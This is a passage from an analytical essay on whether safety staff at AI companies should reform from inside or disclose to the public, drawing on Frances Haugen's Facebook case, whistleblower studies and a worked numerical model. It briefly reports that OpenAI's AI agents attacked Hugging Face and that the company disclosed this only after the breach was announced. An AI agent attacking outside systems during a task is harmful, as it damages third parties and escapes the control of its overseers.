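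Kokotajlo also said that the public evidence was enough to understand the danger without OpenAI's secrets, according to Gazetteer SF, a local news site that interviewed his lawyer, Lawrence Lessig. Lessig had also represented Haugen. If Kokotajlo is right, leaked documents would add little to the general case that advanced AI is dangerous, but they could add much more on particular events, such as a failed test the company left out of its safety report or a warning that executives ignored.

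Incidents in 2026 suggest that AI companies have such events to disclose. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI admitted its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Transformer points out that many dangers could arise while a company is using a model internally, before any customer sees it. At that stage, the staff may be the only people who know about them.

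However, collecting the evidence has become harder. Over several months, Haugen photographed the contents of a forum that was open to the whole company. According to AIWI, insiders said in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, documents and email. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to find out which employees had seen the information. A person copying thousands of pages under such a system would probably have less time than Haugen did.

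### How many safety staff there are, and who controls the company

Civic Integrity had roughly 300 people when Facebook split it up. AIWI reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two or three people in its whole safety organisation for most of 2025. One resignation from a group that small could remove a third or half of it, which gives its members a stronger reason to stay than anyone at Facebook had. An anonymous leak would also be almost impossible, because the company would have so few people to suspect.

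Companies differ in who controls them. At Facebook, the main obstacle to reform was Mark Zuckerberg, whom nobody could outvote. At OpenAI, the staff forced Sam Altman's return in 2023, so a safety researcher there also has to persuade colleagues whose shares may lose value if the company slows down.

Meta is itself an AI company, and the comparison applies to it with little adjustment because Zuckerberg still controls it and advertising still pays for it. When Meta cut hundreds of AI jobs in October 2025, reports suggested that safety and privacy workers were hit particularly hard, according to Transformer.

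### Whether there is time to wait for the courts

Meta's settlement with the states came nearly five years after the first article based on Haugen's documents. AI companies move much faster. Vykhrest notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and OpenAI replaced the model it cancelled in September 2026 in about the same time. A five-year lawsuit would reach judgment long after the model that prompted it had gone out of use.

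How much delay matters depends on the harm. Teenagers will still be using Instagram in 2027, so a late rule can protect them, as could a late rule on companion chatbots. But if the danger is an irreversible catastrophe within a few years, a settlement afterwards would be too late to help. Those who believe that danger is close have good reason to doubt that Haugen's route through the courts would work for them.

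Disclosure can bring faster changes. After leaks, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram and OpenAI dropped its equity clause. After the story about Meta's chatbots, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. The companies' quick concessions were affordable, much like the changes Facebook's integrity staff had won by arguing internally. Pausing the training of a leading model would be far more expensive, and no leak is known to have forced a company to do it.

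### The problem with learning from one famous case

Even if AI companies closely matched Facebook on all these points, Haugen's case would be weak evidence of how often internal reform fails. The case is well known because internal reform failed and she then reached the public. Suppose safety staff at 100 companies each try to change a dangerous product. At 80 they succeed quietly, at 19 they fail and say nothing, and at one they fail and somebody goes to the press. The public hears only about that one failure. It would hear the same story if staff had succeeded quietly at only ten companies and failed quietly at 89.

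Quiet failures are hidden too, so correcting for this bias would make people less certain about reform from inside, but not necessarily more optimistic. Haugen's documents help a little because they cover many proposals, including some that executives accepted. They are decent evidence about how Facebook treated its staff's ideas, but Facebook is only one company, and it has an unusual owner.

Haugen was also an unusual employee, with savings, a supportive family and, eventually, a legal organisation that paid many of her costs. Her experience is little guide to what someone without these advantages would achieve or lose by making a disclosure.

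AIWI's collection has the same problem. The group found more than 70 cases and has published 22, of which 16 are anonymous. It reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact, and people become well-known whistleblowers partly by attracting scrutiny. The personal outcomes vary more. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. Shane Jones, who told regulators and senators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, still works at Microsoft.

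*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a larger sample, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, recording details such as motives, employers and what happened afterwards. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent. The figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

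Half of these people made their first report inside the organisation, but over 80 per cent made their last one to an outsider. Someone whose first report solved the problem would rarely have become notable, so the lists largely leave out internal successes, and these figures don't show that internal reports usually fail. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers and favours famous ones.

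They also found that in at least 53 per cent of the cases, the organisation later had another whistleblower. Disclosure evidently did not end wrongdoing at those organisations, although the median one had about 38,000 employees and could easily have had several unrelated problems.

### Studies of safety and ethics workers

Interviews with people who do this work avoid part of the bias because they can include those who never became famous. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), workers described a gap between the teams that identify risks to users and the people with authority to act. One said it was "super hard for engineering or policy to convince CEOs of anything" by presenting evidence. Others said that executives trusted their own instincts too much and intervened in individual moderation decisions, leaving staff to carry out or defend choices they had not influenced.

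*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) found that many of the researchers interviewed were reluctant or unwilling even to assess the harm their work might do, because their companies' culture emphasised the benefits of innovation. One described a team that built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers. The team disregarded guidelines from the interviewee's research group, which it did not have to follow.

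According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), interviews published by Rakova and colleagues in 2021 found that the influence of staff responsible for the ethical use of AI depended on how much support their organisation gave them. The 2026 paper also notes that several technology companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, so a company can withdraw that support quickly.

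These studies make it unlikely that Facebook's problems were unique. At other companies too, the people who notice a danger often lack the authority to deal with it. But the studies rely on what workers chose to tell researchers, and these findings don't show how many proposals succeeded. If influence depends on support, it should also vary between companies, so an employee would learn more from how their own company handled its last few warnings than from what happened to Civic Integrity.

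### A worked example: stay or disclose?

The choice can be written as a comparison between two quantities, each measured against leaving quietly:

value of staying = years × (faults she finds − faults her replacement would find)

value of disclosing = chance of reform × faults the reform prevents − years × faults her colleagues no longer find

The last term represents the secrecy that a leak may cause for the people who remain, as happened at Meta. The numbers below are invented, and the example treats every fault as equally serious, although real faults vary in seriousness.

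Take again the researcher who finds ten serious faults a year where her replacement would find eight. Suppose her work will matter for three years and the company fixes every fault found. If she stays, six more faults get fixed. If she goes to the press, there is a 30 per cent chance of an outside reform that would prevent 60 faults in that time, or 18 on average. New secrecy rules would cause her colleagues to miss two more faults a year, or six in all. Disclosure therefore has a net benefit of 12 faults, compared with six for staying, so it is the better choice.

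| Assumption changed | Staying adds | Disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| Colleagues miss five faults a year, not two | 6 | 3 |
| The chance of reform is 15 per cent, not 30 | 6 | 3 |
| The company leaves her post empty | 30 | 12 |
| The reform takes five years | 6 | −6 |
| The company fixes only a third of the faults its staff find | 2 | 16 |

Small changes reverse the answer. With everything else as in the first row, staying becomes better if the chance of reform falls below 20 per cent, if secrecy reduces the faults found by more than four a year, or if her replacement would find fewer than six. Disclosure has a larger advantage in the last row than in the first because research that the company ignores is worth little, so little would be lost if she left and her colleagues faced new restrictions.

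Haugen was probably close to that last row, because her misinformation work had no accepted measure of success. Facebook's harms recurred every year, so a late reform could still prevent some of them. An AI researcher who expects the decisive period to end in three years would have to treat a reform that came after that as worthless.

Under California's law, the researcher may also be able to report confidentially to the state attorney general and keep her job, an option Haugen largely lacked. Suppose a report has only a 15 per cent chance of producing the reform and leads to no new secrecy. It would then prevent nine faults in addition to the six the researcher prevents by staying, for a total of 15, which is more than either choice in the first row. The advantage would shrink if the company discovered the report and dismissed her, or if the attorney general did not act.
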